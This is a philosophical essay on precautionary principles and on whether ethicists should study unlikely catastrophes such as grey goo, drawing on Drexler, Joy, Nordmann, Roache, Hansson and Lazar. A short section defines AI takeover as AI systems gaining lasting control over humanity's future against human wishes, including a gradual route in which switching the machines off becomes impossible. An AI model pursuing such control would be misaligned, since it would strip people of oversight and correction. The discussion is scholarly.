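# Precaution as a reason to study unlikely technological catastrophes

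## What the question is and the terms it needs

Grey goo is an imagined catastrophe in which microscopic self-copying machines get out of control and turn the living world into more machines. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced many readers to nanotechnology, the building of things at the scale of atoms and molecules. In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann had already shown that a machine could in principle carry both the instructions and the mechanism for making a complete copy of itself. Drexler applied this idea at the molecular scale, imagining "assemblers" that would pick atoms out of their surroundings and fit them together.

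The danger is that the number of assemblers could double with each round of copying. Starting from one, there would be 2^*k* after *k* rounds, which is about a thousand after ten rounds and about a trillion after forty. Drexler's machines consisted mostly of diamond, a form of carbon, so they could use anything rich in carbon as raw material. The science writer Philip Ball gave sugar, wood and people as examples in a lecture, *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* (2003). He also repeated an estimate that replicating machines could consume the whole biosphere in three or four hours.

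All this took up two paragraphs and a footnote of Drexler's book, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*. The magazine *Omni* picked it up the same year, but it remained mostly a specialists' worry until 2000. In April of that year Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired*. Joy thought that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, and that a simple laboratory accident with them could destroy the biosphere. No assembler had been built when the twenty years ended. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

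Lobbying groups called for a moratorium on nanotechnology. The British government commissioned an inquiry, and its science minister admitted that his own worries centred on grey goo. Many people working on nanotechnology doubted that the machines could work. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides, whom Ball quotes, called assemblers "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle". In 2004 Drexler also played the scenario down. He and Chris Phoenix showed in a paper that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, which removes the incentive to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator would take. The paper's press notice, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), still described runaway replicators as theoretically possible under the laws of physics. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler dismissed the scenario as "an obsolete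 distraction" but maintained that describing the benefits of nanotechnology without the dangers would have been irresponsible.

This case was awkward for ethicists. The usual way to judge a dangerous activity is to weigh how bad the harm would be and how likely it is against the benefits. Here the harm would have been total, but nobody could show that it was likely, put a defensible number on its likelihood, or rule it out. Some philosophers doubted that ethicists should spend time on such cases. The question is whether precaution gives people a reason to study such a possibility before they have proof of harm, and whether it also gives them a reason to do more than study it.

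### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, people face a "risk" when they know both the possible outcomes and the probability of each. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers almost any danger. A bet on one number at a European roulette wheel is a risk in the narrower sense, because the wheel has 37 pockets and the chance of winning is 1 in 37. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's history of hazards that regulators were slow to act on, gives asbestos from 1965 onwards as a technological example. By then researchers knew which diseases the dust caused and could estimate how often it caused them.

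Knightian uncertainty is a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The economist Frank Knight distinguished it from risk in 1921. Somebody who takes a job at a newly founded company, for example, knows that it may succeed or fail but not how likely either outcome is. The European Environment Agency classifies the use of antibiotics in animal feed as a case of Knightian uncertainty from 1969. Scientists knew that the practice might make the drugs less effective in people, but not how likely that was.

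In a state of ignorance, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. The buyer of an old house may set money aside for damp and a leaking roof, then spend it on a fault they had never heard of. Before 1974, the makers and users of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were in this position. They had not considered damage to the ozone layer at all, rather than considering it and judging the danger small.

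The borders between these states are gradual. An engineer may know only that the chance of a failure lies between 1 and 10 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* counts such partial knowledge as uncertainty, though the engineer can treat it as risk if the range is narrow enough. A hazard can also move from one state to another as people learn more. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos dust, was a matter of ignorance before 1959 and of risk a few years later.

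Calculation can sometimes serve the same purpose before any harm occurs. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy recounts that a revised calculation lowered the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million, and that Teller was later able to dismiss the danger entirely.

Grey goo is a case of Knightian uncertainty, meaning that the outcome can be named but nobody can defend a probability for it. Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* analyses the scenario quantitatively, renaming it "global ecophagy", or roughly "the eating of the global environment". Because the paper analyses how replicators could spread once somebody has built them, it leaves open how likely anybody is to build them.

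### Catastrophic harm and irreversible harm

Harm is catastrophic when the deaths or losses are so great that they affect a whole society, or all of humanity, rather than particular people and places. Harm is irreversible when no later effort can restore the loss within any period that matters to those who suffer it. Writers on precaution often mention the two together, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), gives each its own precautionary principle.

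The influenza pandemic of 1918 was a catastrophe that humanity recovered from. It killed tens of millions of people within about two years, but the world's population soon exceeded its earlier level and the affected societies carried on. The extinction of a snail that lives on a single island, by contrast, is irreversible but harms hardly anyone.

The 1918 influenza was reversible for humanity as a whole but irreversible for each person it killed. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) observes that any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs only one way. The word "irreversible" is therefore useful only if the speaker specifies what cannot come back, such as a person, a population, a species, or a form of government. Grey goo would be catastrophic and irreversible whichever of these the speaker meant, since it would leave nobody to repair the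 damage.

### The three parts of a precautionary principle

A precautionary principle is any principle on which lack of proof that something is harmful does not by itself excuse inaction, or on which possible harm requires action. That covers a great many principles, from weak ones that merely reject an excuse to strong ones that demand protection. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that they share a structure, which Turner and Hartzell (2004) summarise in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. Each version has a damage condition, which fixes what kind of harm is bad enough to count. Each has a knowledge condition, which fixes how well supported the link between the activity and the harm must be. And each has a remedy. Put together:

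If activity *A* might lead to effect *E*, *E* meets the damage condition, and the evidence that *A* leads to *E* meets the knowledge condition, then the precautionary principle requires the remedy.

Each part can be specified in different ways, and the choice matters a great deal. The knowledge condition can be set anywhere from bare possibility to something close to proof. The European Environment Agency illustrates part of that range with two familiar standards, the "reasonable grounds for concern" that the European Commission requires before precautionary action and the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law. The remedy can be anything from halting the activity to funding research.

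Molecular assemblers show how much depends on the remedy alone. The two principles below share a damage condition and a knowledge condition.

| | "Ban it" | "Study it" |
|---|---|---|
| Damage condition | Destruction of the biosphere | Destruction of the biosphere |
| Knowledge condition | Someone has described a mechanism that breaks no law of physics; no probability is available | Someone has described a mechanism that breaks no law of physics; no probability is available |
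| Remedy | Nobody may develop self-replicating assemblers | Researchers investigate whether anyone could build such assemblers, how they would spread, what would stop them, and what their designers would owe to everyone else |

Two people could agree on every fact about assemblers, and on how terrible grey goo would be, and still accept different rows at the bottom of this table. The ban binds every laboratory in the world and gives up whatever good the technology would have brought, while the study mainly costs whoever funds it. The two remedies can also conflict, because Joy's relinquishment extended to the pursuit of knowledge, and a ban that broad could stop some of the research that the other principle calls for.

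Official statements often don't specify a remedy. The much-quoted Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, calls for "precautionary measures" without naming any. Turner and Hartzell separate four things the phrase might mean. Abstinence is not doing *A* at all. Prevention lowers the probability of *E* given *A*. Mitigation reduces the harm while the activity goes on, and amelioration repairs the damage afterwards, perhaps through a scheme the developer set up in advance. Research doesn't fit neatly into any of the four, because on its own it changes what people know but not the activity itself.

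### Possible responses, from attention to a ban

For the difference between study and regulation, a more useful way to sort remedies is by what they cost and how far they force people to do things. From the lightest to the heaviest:

1. Attention. People with relevant knowledge describe the possibility and discuss it in public, as Drexler did in 1986. This takes little beyond their time.
2. Research. Somebody pays for work on the mechanism, the likelihood, the possible defences and the ethical questions. The sums have tended to be small beside what developers receive. David Gee, in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), reports that the European Union put €28.5 billion of public research money into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over two decades, and that about 3 per cent of it went to investigating their possible hazards.
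3. Monitoring. Observers watch a technology in use for early signs of harm. The British register of mesothelioma cases is an example.
4. Required disclosure. The law obliges developers to report what they are making and what they know about its dangers. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation of 2006, manufacturers must register substances and supply safety data.
5. Restriction. The state allows the technology but limits who may use it, or for what. European authorities stopped farmers from using some antibiotics to make animals grow faster, which did not stop vets from treating sick animals with antibiotics.
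6. A ban. Nobody may develop or use the technology. Joy took the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a model for relinquishment.

More coercive responses do not always cost more. A worldwide network of sensors, for example, would cost far more than a rule about labels. Coercion divides the responses more sharply than cost does, because disclosure rules, restrictions and bans all compel developers, while attention and research demand nothing from them. "Study" here means ethical analysis and the empirical and technical research that informs it, but not rules that restrict what others may do. Monitoring is the borderline case. It is study when doctors count cancers in hospital records, but part of regulation when inspectors have a legal right to enter a laboratory.

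Governments can also combine restriction with research. The European Union's 2002 food safety law lets authorities impose provisional measures when they have identified a possible harm to health but the science is still uncertain, pending the information needed for a fuller assessment.

### AI takeover and proven harm

AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. This is narrower than "AI disaster". If a faulty AI system shut down a power grid and thousands of people died, that would be a disaster but not a takeover, because people would still control what happened next. A government that used AI to oppress its citizens would not count either, because humans would still be in control. If engineers lost control of a system for a week and then switched it off, that would also not count, because the loss of control would be temporary.

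The definition of a takeover doesn't specify its speed or the systems' motive. The systems might seize control suddenly, or people might lose it gradually. Joy quotes a description of the gradual route from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In it, people hand over more and more decisions because the machines make them better, until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". That outcome is a takeover if people want control back and cannot get it. A takeover is irreversible by definition because the systems' control has to last. How many people it would kill, if any, depends on what the systems did with their control.

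Proven harm is harm that has already occurred and that investigators can trace to a technology in use. Smokers were dying of lung cancer long before scientists established the cause, so their deaths were not yet proven harm. Gee uses this delay to distinguish precaution from prevention: in the 1950s and 1960s governments could have taken precautions against a likely hazard, but by the 1990s they could only prevent a known one. AI takeover and grey goo are not proven harms because neither has happened. This classification does not indicate how strong the evidence for a future harm is, since even a dam that engineers expect to burst next spring has not yet done proven harm.

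## Whether ethicists should study technologies that may never exist

The case for studying a harm that has not happened, and may never happen, runs like this:

1. Some technologies that people might build could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.
2. Nobody can dismiss the possibility on present knowledge.
3. Uncertainty about the harm is not a good enough reason to wait.
4. Study is cheap beside the harm.
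5. Study has to start early to be of use.
6. Therefore people have a reason to study the possibility now, before they have proof of harm.

With grey goo, the harm would be the loss of the biosphere. Drexler's assemblers break no known law of physics, which supports the second premise, and the study would cost a few salaries. None of the premises requires the harm to be likely, and the conclusion doesn't restrict anyone.

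In 2007, Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, two editors of an early collection on nanoethics (the ethics of nanotechnology), argued that if a political course could lead to a war that killed millions of people, people would have to consider that possibility seriously, however remote it was. They added that people had once thought radio, aeroplanes and the personal computer impossible or impractical. They concluded that it was prudent to treat most predicted technologies as reasonable until somebody proved otherwise. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson quotes them in order to disagree in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020).

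### Jonas and the duty to look ahead

The German philosopher Hans Jonas made a version of this argument before nanotechnology existed, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984). He thought earlier moral philosophers had dealt mostly with people nearby and consequences that soon appeared, whereas the effects of modern technology build up over generations and reach people who had no say in them. He concluded that the first duty of an ethics for such an age is to picture the distant effects of what people are doing now. The worst of those effects have no precedent, so people cannot learn about them from experience and must partly imagine them.

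Jonas also argued that when the survival of humanity is at stake, a pessimistic forecast should carry more weight than an optimistic one. His reason was that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He added that the right to gamble with one's own possessions does not extend to what belongs to everyone.

The duty to picture distant effects requires people to study them. The priority of the bad forecast goes further, because it governs how they act on what they find and can require them to give up a technology. The six steps above rely only on the duty, which someone could accept while rejecting the priority.

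In an essay in Schummer and Baird's *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (2004), Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum of the École Polytechnique ask whether anybody can do what Jonas demands. Under a common principle of ethics, nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Yet the complexity that makes it urgent to foresee what a technology will do also prevents people from foreseeing it with confidence. Dupuy and Grinbaum also doubt that research always helps, because people sometimes discover hidden complications and end up less certain than before. That is a fair warning against expecting study to deliver a forecast, but it does not make study pointless, since engineers who discover that they have less control over a process than they thought have learned something they needed to know.

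Dupuy and Grinbaum think that people often fail to head off a catastrophe because they don't believe it will happen, even when they know it is coming: "we do not believe what we know". Governments used to wait for the catastrophe itself before acting, as if only the event could justify expecting it. The essay also cites the English researcher David Fleming, who found in many cases that a community tends to recognise a risk only to the extent that it thinks a solution exists. Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that people act on information and past experience. A unique event offers neither, so people do nothing if they are free to do nothing. The essay proposes a continual assessment, in which a society keeps in view an image of the future that is bad enough to repel people and credible enough to make them act.

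The evidence here is a collection of cases and an analogy with betting experiments, so it does not show how common such disbelief is. It also applies only where people already know about the danger, as in a town that ignores its own flood maps. Nobody knew that grey goo would happen, so doubting it did not show a lack of courage. A vivid image of grey goo would have produced a belief that the evidence did not support.

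### Three objections to speculative ethics

In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, accused much of nanoethics of producing such beliefs. His main target was the debate about human enhancement technologies, which would supposedly extend life without limit or connect minds directly to machines. He called the practice speculative ethics and had three objections to it.

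One of Nordmann's objections is that speculative ethicists slide from "if" to "then". They start by saying that certain consequences would follow if a technology became possible, then drop the condition and treat the consequences as needing attention now. His clearest example is immortality. He says it is perfectly legitimate to observe that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anybody who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant time is already complicit in murder. This version adds a duty to support the research without making immortality any more likely. Nordmann does not attribute it to anybody in particular. His closest example is a remark by the longevity advocate Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing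 it by defeating ageing.

Extrapolating from past progress can also lead people to drop the "if" from claims about a future technology. In 2002, completely paralysed patients could spell out words through a brain–computer interface at 2 bits a minute. By 2006, they had reached 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, a similar rate of progress might let such patients communicate at roughly the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann admired the therapy but objected that no existing trend led from steering a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts, since nobody had settled whether a thought is something located in one person's brain.

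Nordmann found the same habit in the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence rests on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Bostrom therefore thought it important to consider that such machines might arrive within fifty years. Nordmann read this as an inference from "we cannot be sure it is impossible" to "we must take it seriously", and compared it to creationists' demand that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or give creationism equal standing.

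The example has aged badly. By 2025 the philosopher Seth Lazar, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, could describe general-purpose models that generate almost any content a talented person could. Nordmann's point about the reasoning still stands, because the passage he quoted gives no evidence about machines, and a forecast made on poor grounds can still come true. But he had called the prospect "incredible", and his sense of what was incredible turned out to be a poor guide to which prospects to dismiss.

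Enthusiasm is also a poor guide to which technologies ethicists should study. King, Whitaker and Jones recall in *Speculative Ethics* (2011) that in 1999 the geneticist Francis Collins imagined a patient in 2010 whose doctor orders a battery of genetic tests and prescribes preventive drugs based on the results. In 2010, sequencing a person's genome still had little effect on their care.

Nordmann used global warming as his example of a proper conditional. "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades" has the same grammar as the sentences he attacked. But people responded to it by asking whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and what could stop it, not by working out an ethics for life under water. These questions concerned the past and the present, and answering them required no assumptions about new inventions or scientific breakthroughs.

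This contrast leaves more room for study than Nordmann's tone suggests. Finding out whether a trend is real requires study, which climate scientists had to begin before they had the answer. The difference is that the truth of the "if" comes before the ethics of the "then". In Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, the physicist Richard Jones lists recommendations from another paper by Nordmann. One is for an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility. Another is for scientists to distinguish publicly between what is physically possible and what is technically feasible. Drexler had shown at most that assemblers were physically possible. So Nordmann was calling for technical research into the "if" while rejecting ethical analysis that took it for granted, and "study", as defined earlier, covers both.

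Nordmann objects that ethical concern is a limited resource, which people "must not" squander "on incredible futures". While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremor or severe depression at the flick of a switch. The technique also changes mood. Nordmann called this influence disturbing and reminiscent of people run by remote control, and he thought the technique clearly called for ethicists' attention. He similarly compared molecular manufacturing with ordinary new materials, noting that hardly any twentieth-century technical development had mattered more than plastics.

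Nordmann's remaining objection is that some of the questions make no sense. He argued that people cannot imagine being something other than what they are, because the wants and standards they would judge by belong to their present selves. They therefore cannot tell whether humanity would be better if more people resembled Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and Nordmann wondered whether a crowd of such people would start beating one another up. Enthusiasts avoid the problem by treating a person as a set of functions to be improved separately, such as strength and intelligence, but he thought they were then discussing a product rather than a human life.

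Whether or not this objection works against enhancement, it does not apply to catastrophe. Grey goo would kill people as they are now, with the wants they have now, and everybody understands what it would mean for them to die. The dispute over premise 1 therefore concerns only futures in which technology transforms people instead of killing or subjugating them.

### What attention costs

Lin and Allhoff answered the charge of wasted effort by suggesting that it is better to raise a concern that proves irrelevant than to be unprepared for one that proves real. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, replied that this overlooks the value of what the same people could otherwise have done with their time. By 2009 nanoethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. Ethicists were discussing how to protect privacy once machines could routinely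 read thoughts, although nobody could predict how the brain would adapt to implants. Few of them were writing about remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals. Nordmann and Rip wanted "reality checks" to examine the quality of a promise before anyone debates its ethics. *From Nano to Quantum* (2025) takes up the same demand in discussing the ethics of quantum technology.

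How much the reply proves depends partly on whether the amount of attention ethicists can give is fixed. King and colleagues think attention is scarce. They cite stem-cell research, where the dispute over the moral status of embryos left informed consent and the exploitation of women largely neglected. They also think grey goo probably took up attention that ethicists could have given to the toxicity of nanomaterials, but they offer no measurement. Other evidence suggests that attention can grow. The Human Genome Project set aside 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, which drew in people and produced work that would not otherwise have existed. Nanoethics had a recognised shortage of work in 2003, but six years later Nordmann and Rip counted a hundred papers. Lazar concludes that whether work on one issue takes from another or adds to it is an empirical question,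 which holds for AI as well.

Even if the stock can grow, an ethicist who spends this year on assemblers cannot spend it on hospitals. Suppose a team's year of work on assemblers would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people by one in a million, saving one life in expectation. If the same team could have saved five lives by improving the rules for consent in clinical trials, studying assemblers was the wrong choice, even though the team's salaries are tiny compared with the harm of a million deaths. We should compare what the study would achieve with what its best alternative would achieve, whereas Premise 4 compares the cost of the study with the size of the harm.

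Nobody can estimate a probability such as "one in a million" for these catastrophes. Under this Knightian uncertainty, neither the ethicist nor the critic can show whether the ethicist's year was worthwhile. Nordmann and Rip say only that there are good reasons to think the opportunity costs are too high, and they give examples of neglected topics without estimating those costs.

Studying a technology can also spread hype and fear. When ethicists discuss a technology, they lend credibility to claims about its power, and Nordmann and Rip noticed that its most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical debate. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) makes a related complaint about speculation on AI, which he attributes partly to people exploiting the economic and political turmoil around the technology. Drexler said in 2004 that the old grey goo story was interfering with current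 research, and King and colleagues report that some environmental groups had apparently used it to win support for their objections to profiteering. These effects depend on how people present the work. A technical paper on whether assemblers are feasible would generate less hype and fear than a magazine cover.

### Whether speculation is the real problem

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the focus on speculation is a distraction. She argued that if ethicists confined themselves to current issues, or to those most likely to arise, scientists would have no ethical guidance for what they were about to do, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be ruled out. In her view, ethicists and scientists should instead ask how to maximise what is most valuable. She set aside the claim that some of the questions are unintelligible, but doubted that any are.

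Roache's example, which Hansson quotes, was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator then under construction near Geneva. Some people sued to stop it because they feared it would destroy the earth. Roache called the chance of this extremely slim, but argued that an unlikely event can be so bad that preparing for it brings the best net benefits. Hansson replies that physicists could explain why the collider was safe. Particles from space with the same or higher energies strike the earth all the time without destroying it.

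Roache was right that a tiny chance of an enormous loss can justify effort, though Hansson was also right that the fear about the collider had no good basis. He could say so because physicists had looked into it, and their safety review cost very little compared with abandoning the collider.

Roache's position is weaker where nobody has a probability. To maximise value, people have to weigh each outcome by its chance of happening, and a scenario is speculative precisely when that chance is unknown. Whether a scenario is speculative therefore matters, because her method needs the missing probability. Her position is stronger against a simple rule that ethicists should work only on what is likely.

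Roache made a similar criticism of John Weckert and James Moor, who had proposed a precautionary principle for nanotechnology that applies only to "credible" threats. She pointed out that their principle would ignore some dangers that an ordinary cost–benefit analysis would count, even though precaution is usually regarded as the more risk-averse approach. For example, a dam might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting in any given year and drowning 50,000 people. Few residents would call a flood a credible threat, but the expected toll is five deaths a year, and a cheap repair would be worth making.

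Roache's criticism succeeds if "credible" means "likely", because the condition is then too strict. It fails if "credible" means "supported", so that a threat counts once somebody can point to a mechanism, a model or early signs. The dam then meets the condition even if its failure is very improbable, because engineers understand how dams fail and can say how often. On this reading, the condition excludes only dangers that nobody has given a reason to expect, and a cost–benefit analyst has no figures for those either.

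### Exploring a possibility and judging a case

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, took a middle position. If Nordmann was right, large parts of nanoethics were misguided, and the field had to either change its approach or refute him. Grunwald proposed reclassifying the study of remote possibilities as exploratory philosophy, which he considered legitimate but distinct from applied ethics. Applied ethicists judge a case, so they need to know roughly who will do what to whom. Exploratory philosophers ask what a vision of the future reveals about how people understand themselves and their technology, and how well supported each of its assumptions is.

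The second of these tasks is the useful one for catastrophes. Grunwald notes that all ethics of technology depends on assumptions about the future, which are uncertain to varying degrees, so somebody has to sort them. Grey goo could consume the biosphere in a few hours only if somebody can build an assembler, it can feed on ordinary living matter, and its copies keep doubling without running short of energy or meeting a defence. Freitas's calculations address how the copies would spread, but not whether anybody could build the first assembler. Listing the assumptions separately makes readers less likely to overlook a weak one because another is strong.

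*The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (2023) adds a reason to explore early: philosophers can find the research questions and build the concepts that others will need once a technology is imminent. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) argues for matching the ethical method to the maturity of the technology, which would leave detailed verdicts for the later stages. Under both proposals, exploration still takes time away from applied ethics. But they prevent the slide from "if" to "then", because someone who has not assumed that a technology is coming has no basis for prescribing how to respond to its arrival.

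Hansson judges invented examples differently in moral theory and in applied ethics. In moral theory, an invented example is relevant if it falls within the scope that the theory claims. Facts about butterflies can't test a theory of bird flight, and a story about duplicated and teleported minds counts against a theory of personal identity only if the theory is meant to cover such minds. Philosophers tend to assume that their theories cover every conceivable being, and Hansson wants them to argue for this. Examples in moral theory have no practical consequences, but somebody may act on the results of applied ethics. He therefore calls unrealistic scenarios in applied ethics "positively harmful" when they draw attention away from urgent problems.

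Nordmann also accepts the use of such scenarios in theoretical ethics. Descartes imagined a demon who deceived him about everything he perceived, and philosophers learn from the demon without believing in it. Grey goo could be used in the same way, for example to test whether destroying all life is worse than killing every person now living. But an ethicist who recommends laboratory safeguards because of grey goo is doing applied ethics and should give the laboratory some evidence.

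In Hansson's view, evidence is usually replaced by a "mere possibility argument", which says that nobody should take an action because it might lead to a terrible result. He grants that such arguments are sometimes sound. If a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and says he will pull the trigger for fun, it is reasonable to stop him because the gun may be loaded. This case is easy because the visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down. But almost any action could conceivably end in disaster, and people cannot act on every such possibility.

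Science can refute many of these arguments. In 1969, people feared that polywater, a supposed form of water, would grow at the expense of ordinary water until it had replaced all of it and ended life on earth. Some proposed precautions. Chemists found the alleged properties highly implausible, and the substance soon turned out not to exist. Scientists were right to dismiss the speculation, as Hansson says, but they looked into it first. The episode suggests that such a claim needs a quick check by chemists rather than study by ethicists.

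Precaution sometimes goes beyond study, as it did with genetic engineering. In July 1974, soon after the first successful experiments, researchers voluntarily deferred some work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. After intense study, participants at a February 1975 conference agreed that the dangers were manageable, and the experiments resumed with safeguards. The pause lasted less than a year because researchers used it to find out what they needed to know. Hansson thinks later evidence has shown that the decision to resume was right, yet more than forty years later some activists and ethicists still described the technology as largely unknown and potentially disastrous. Restrictions can also outlast the need for them. In the early 1980s many countries imposed a lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men, and many kept it after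 better tests had made a much shorter deferral sufficient.

### How early study has to start

Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Anticipatory ethics* endorses the premise about timing in general terms, saying that ethical analysis is most useful in advance, so that policy does not lag behind technology. Bioethics is a partial counterexample. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (2007) points out that when bioethics began in earnest in the 1960s, its subject matter had existed for a long time, in medicine's case since time immemorial. Bioethicists could observe the practices they studied, while nanoethicists were trying to found a discipline on technologies that did not yet exist.

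Bioethics could start late because medical abuses, however terrible, left people able to investigate them and change the rules. Grey goo would leave no one to do either, so waiting for an observed case before studying a harm of that kind means never studying it.

Early ethical work can also be useful when forecasts turn out to be wrong. The ethicists attached to the Human Genome Project studied how employers and insurers might use genetic information. Personalised medicine came far more slowly than Collins had imagined, but King and colleagues judge that the work helped lawmakers and professional bodies write suitable rules in time. It succeeded in large part because its scope was modest. Genetic tests already existed, as did employers with a motive to misuse them.

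The dispute has since moved to AI. OwnYourAI's *Risks and Realities of Speculative Ethics* summarises an article that applies Nordmann's criticism there. On this account, hypothetical threats from AI divert attention from existing harms, such as biased algorithms, invasions of privacy and a lack of accountability, so ethicists should concentrate on tangible effects and plausible risks. Its historical example is grey goo, a speculative fear that supposedly led to overregulation of nanotechnology. The summary cites no regulation that the fear produced, and the British inquiry was itself a form of study. The argument also largely leaves out risks that are plausible but still in the future, though its own standard would include them.

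Lazar thinks that ethicists should look ahead when a technology is advancing quickly, discoveries can reach society soon after researchers make them, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some means of influencing which outcome they get. He judges that AI meets all four conditions, though he concedes that the one about speed of deployment is contentious. Assemblers in 1986 met the condition about outcomes and arguably none of the others.

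Lazar's example of success is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would produce predictable biases, proposed remedies, and argued against deploying the worst systems. Lazar credits them with keeping the actual harm smaller than readers of their work might have expected. This is hard to verify because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The researchers also had working systems to test, so the example supports starting before a harm is widespread, but not necessarily before the technology exists.

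For technologies that don't yet exist, Lazar proposes a "technological horizon", which covers the futures people can understand reasonably well from present systems and institutions. An ethicist working within this horizon can say which features of a plausible successor to present systems would make a bad outcome more or less likely, without predicting what will happen overall. Work on futures beyond the horizon tends to become redundant once better evidence comes in. Lazar thinks that even AI able to transform every sector of society probably lies within the horizon, because it is likely to resemble existing systems and come from existing companies, but he accepts that experts disagree.

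This overlaps with Nordmann's view that ethicists could recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether the vision behind it already underpins funded research. Where it does, they can question the vision as a fact about the present. Lazar does this with companies that say they are working towards "safe" superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He need not believe they will succeed to ask how the public would keep democratic control over such a system, and to object if a company has no answer.

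### Which premises survive

The second premise is the weakest. Nobody could dismiss polywater until chemists had investigated it, and nobody can dismiss the countless disasters that no one has imagined. Being unable to dismiss a possibility justifies only a brief check. Sustained work requires some positive support for the possibility, though how much is a separate question.

Premise 4 is false as a general rule, because even a small cost can be a waste. It holds for a brief check but becomes harder to defend as the programme grows. Premise 5 is sound for irreversible harms if the researchers have something definite enough to examine. Premises 1 and 3 hold almost as stated. Even Nordmann, who wanted evidence before ethicists studied a technology, did not require them to prove harm first.

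These corrections divide the decision to study a technology into a series of smaller decisions. Scientists first ask whether anyone could build it and what that would take. If the answer is discouraging, as it was with polywater, they stop, and little has been lost. If the technology still seems possible, there is a case for more technical work and for ethicists to join in, and their questions can become more specific as the technology does. Applied to assemblers in 1986, this procedure would have justified funding a feasibility report and perhaps calculations like those of Freitas, but not a new economic ethics for the age of abundance that assemblers were supposed to bring.

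## Weak and strong precautionary principles and Sunstein's objection

The third premise of the argument for early study, that uncertainty about a harm is not a good enough reason to wait, is a weak precautionary principle. Hardly anybody rejects it, so writers on precaution disagree mostly about whether it is worth stating and about stronger principles, which also prescribe a response to a possible harm.

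### The Rio and Wingspread texts

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", the principle bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

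The Wingspread statement came out of a three-day meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the 32 participants thought that existing methods, such as cost–benefit analysis, gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove damage afterwards. Their statement differs from Principle 15 in nearly every part.

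| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | States, according to their capabilities | Governments, companies, communities, scientists and other individuals |
| Damage condition | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Harm to human health or the environment |
| Knowledge condition | A threat, without full scientific certainty | A threat, even if science has not fully established some causes and effects |
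| Remedy | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty | Precautionary measures |
| Burden of proof | No rule | On whoever proposes the activity |
| Procedure | No rule | Open, informed and democratic, with a look at all the alternatives, including no action |

The Rio and Wingspread principles have almost the same knowledge conditions but very different damage conditions. A threat of mild skin rashes would satisfy the Wingspread condition but not the Rio one. The remedies also differ in kind. Rio's Principle 15 removes one excuse for inaction, but a government can still do nothing for another reason, such as the expense. The Wingspread statement says people should take measures, without limiting their cost.

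Howard, in *Eight Tenets of Precaution*, finds three explicit tenets in the Wingspread text, about when to take measures, who has to prove what, and how to reach the decision. Only the first has a counterpart in Principle 15. Clarke (2009) points out in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* that the strength of the Wingspread statement depends most on the tenet about proof. The statement is a weak principle if a company only has to present evidence that the benefits of its product exceed the costs, and a strong one if the company has to establish that the product carries no risk whatsoever of serious harm. Clarke's example of an unambiguously strong principle is the declaration of a 1994 conference on European seas, under which "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is enough to stop an activity if its worst case is sufficiently serious.

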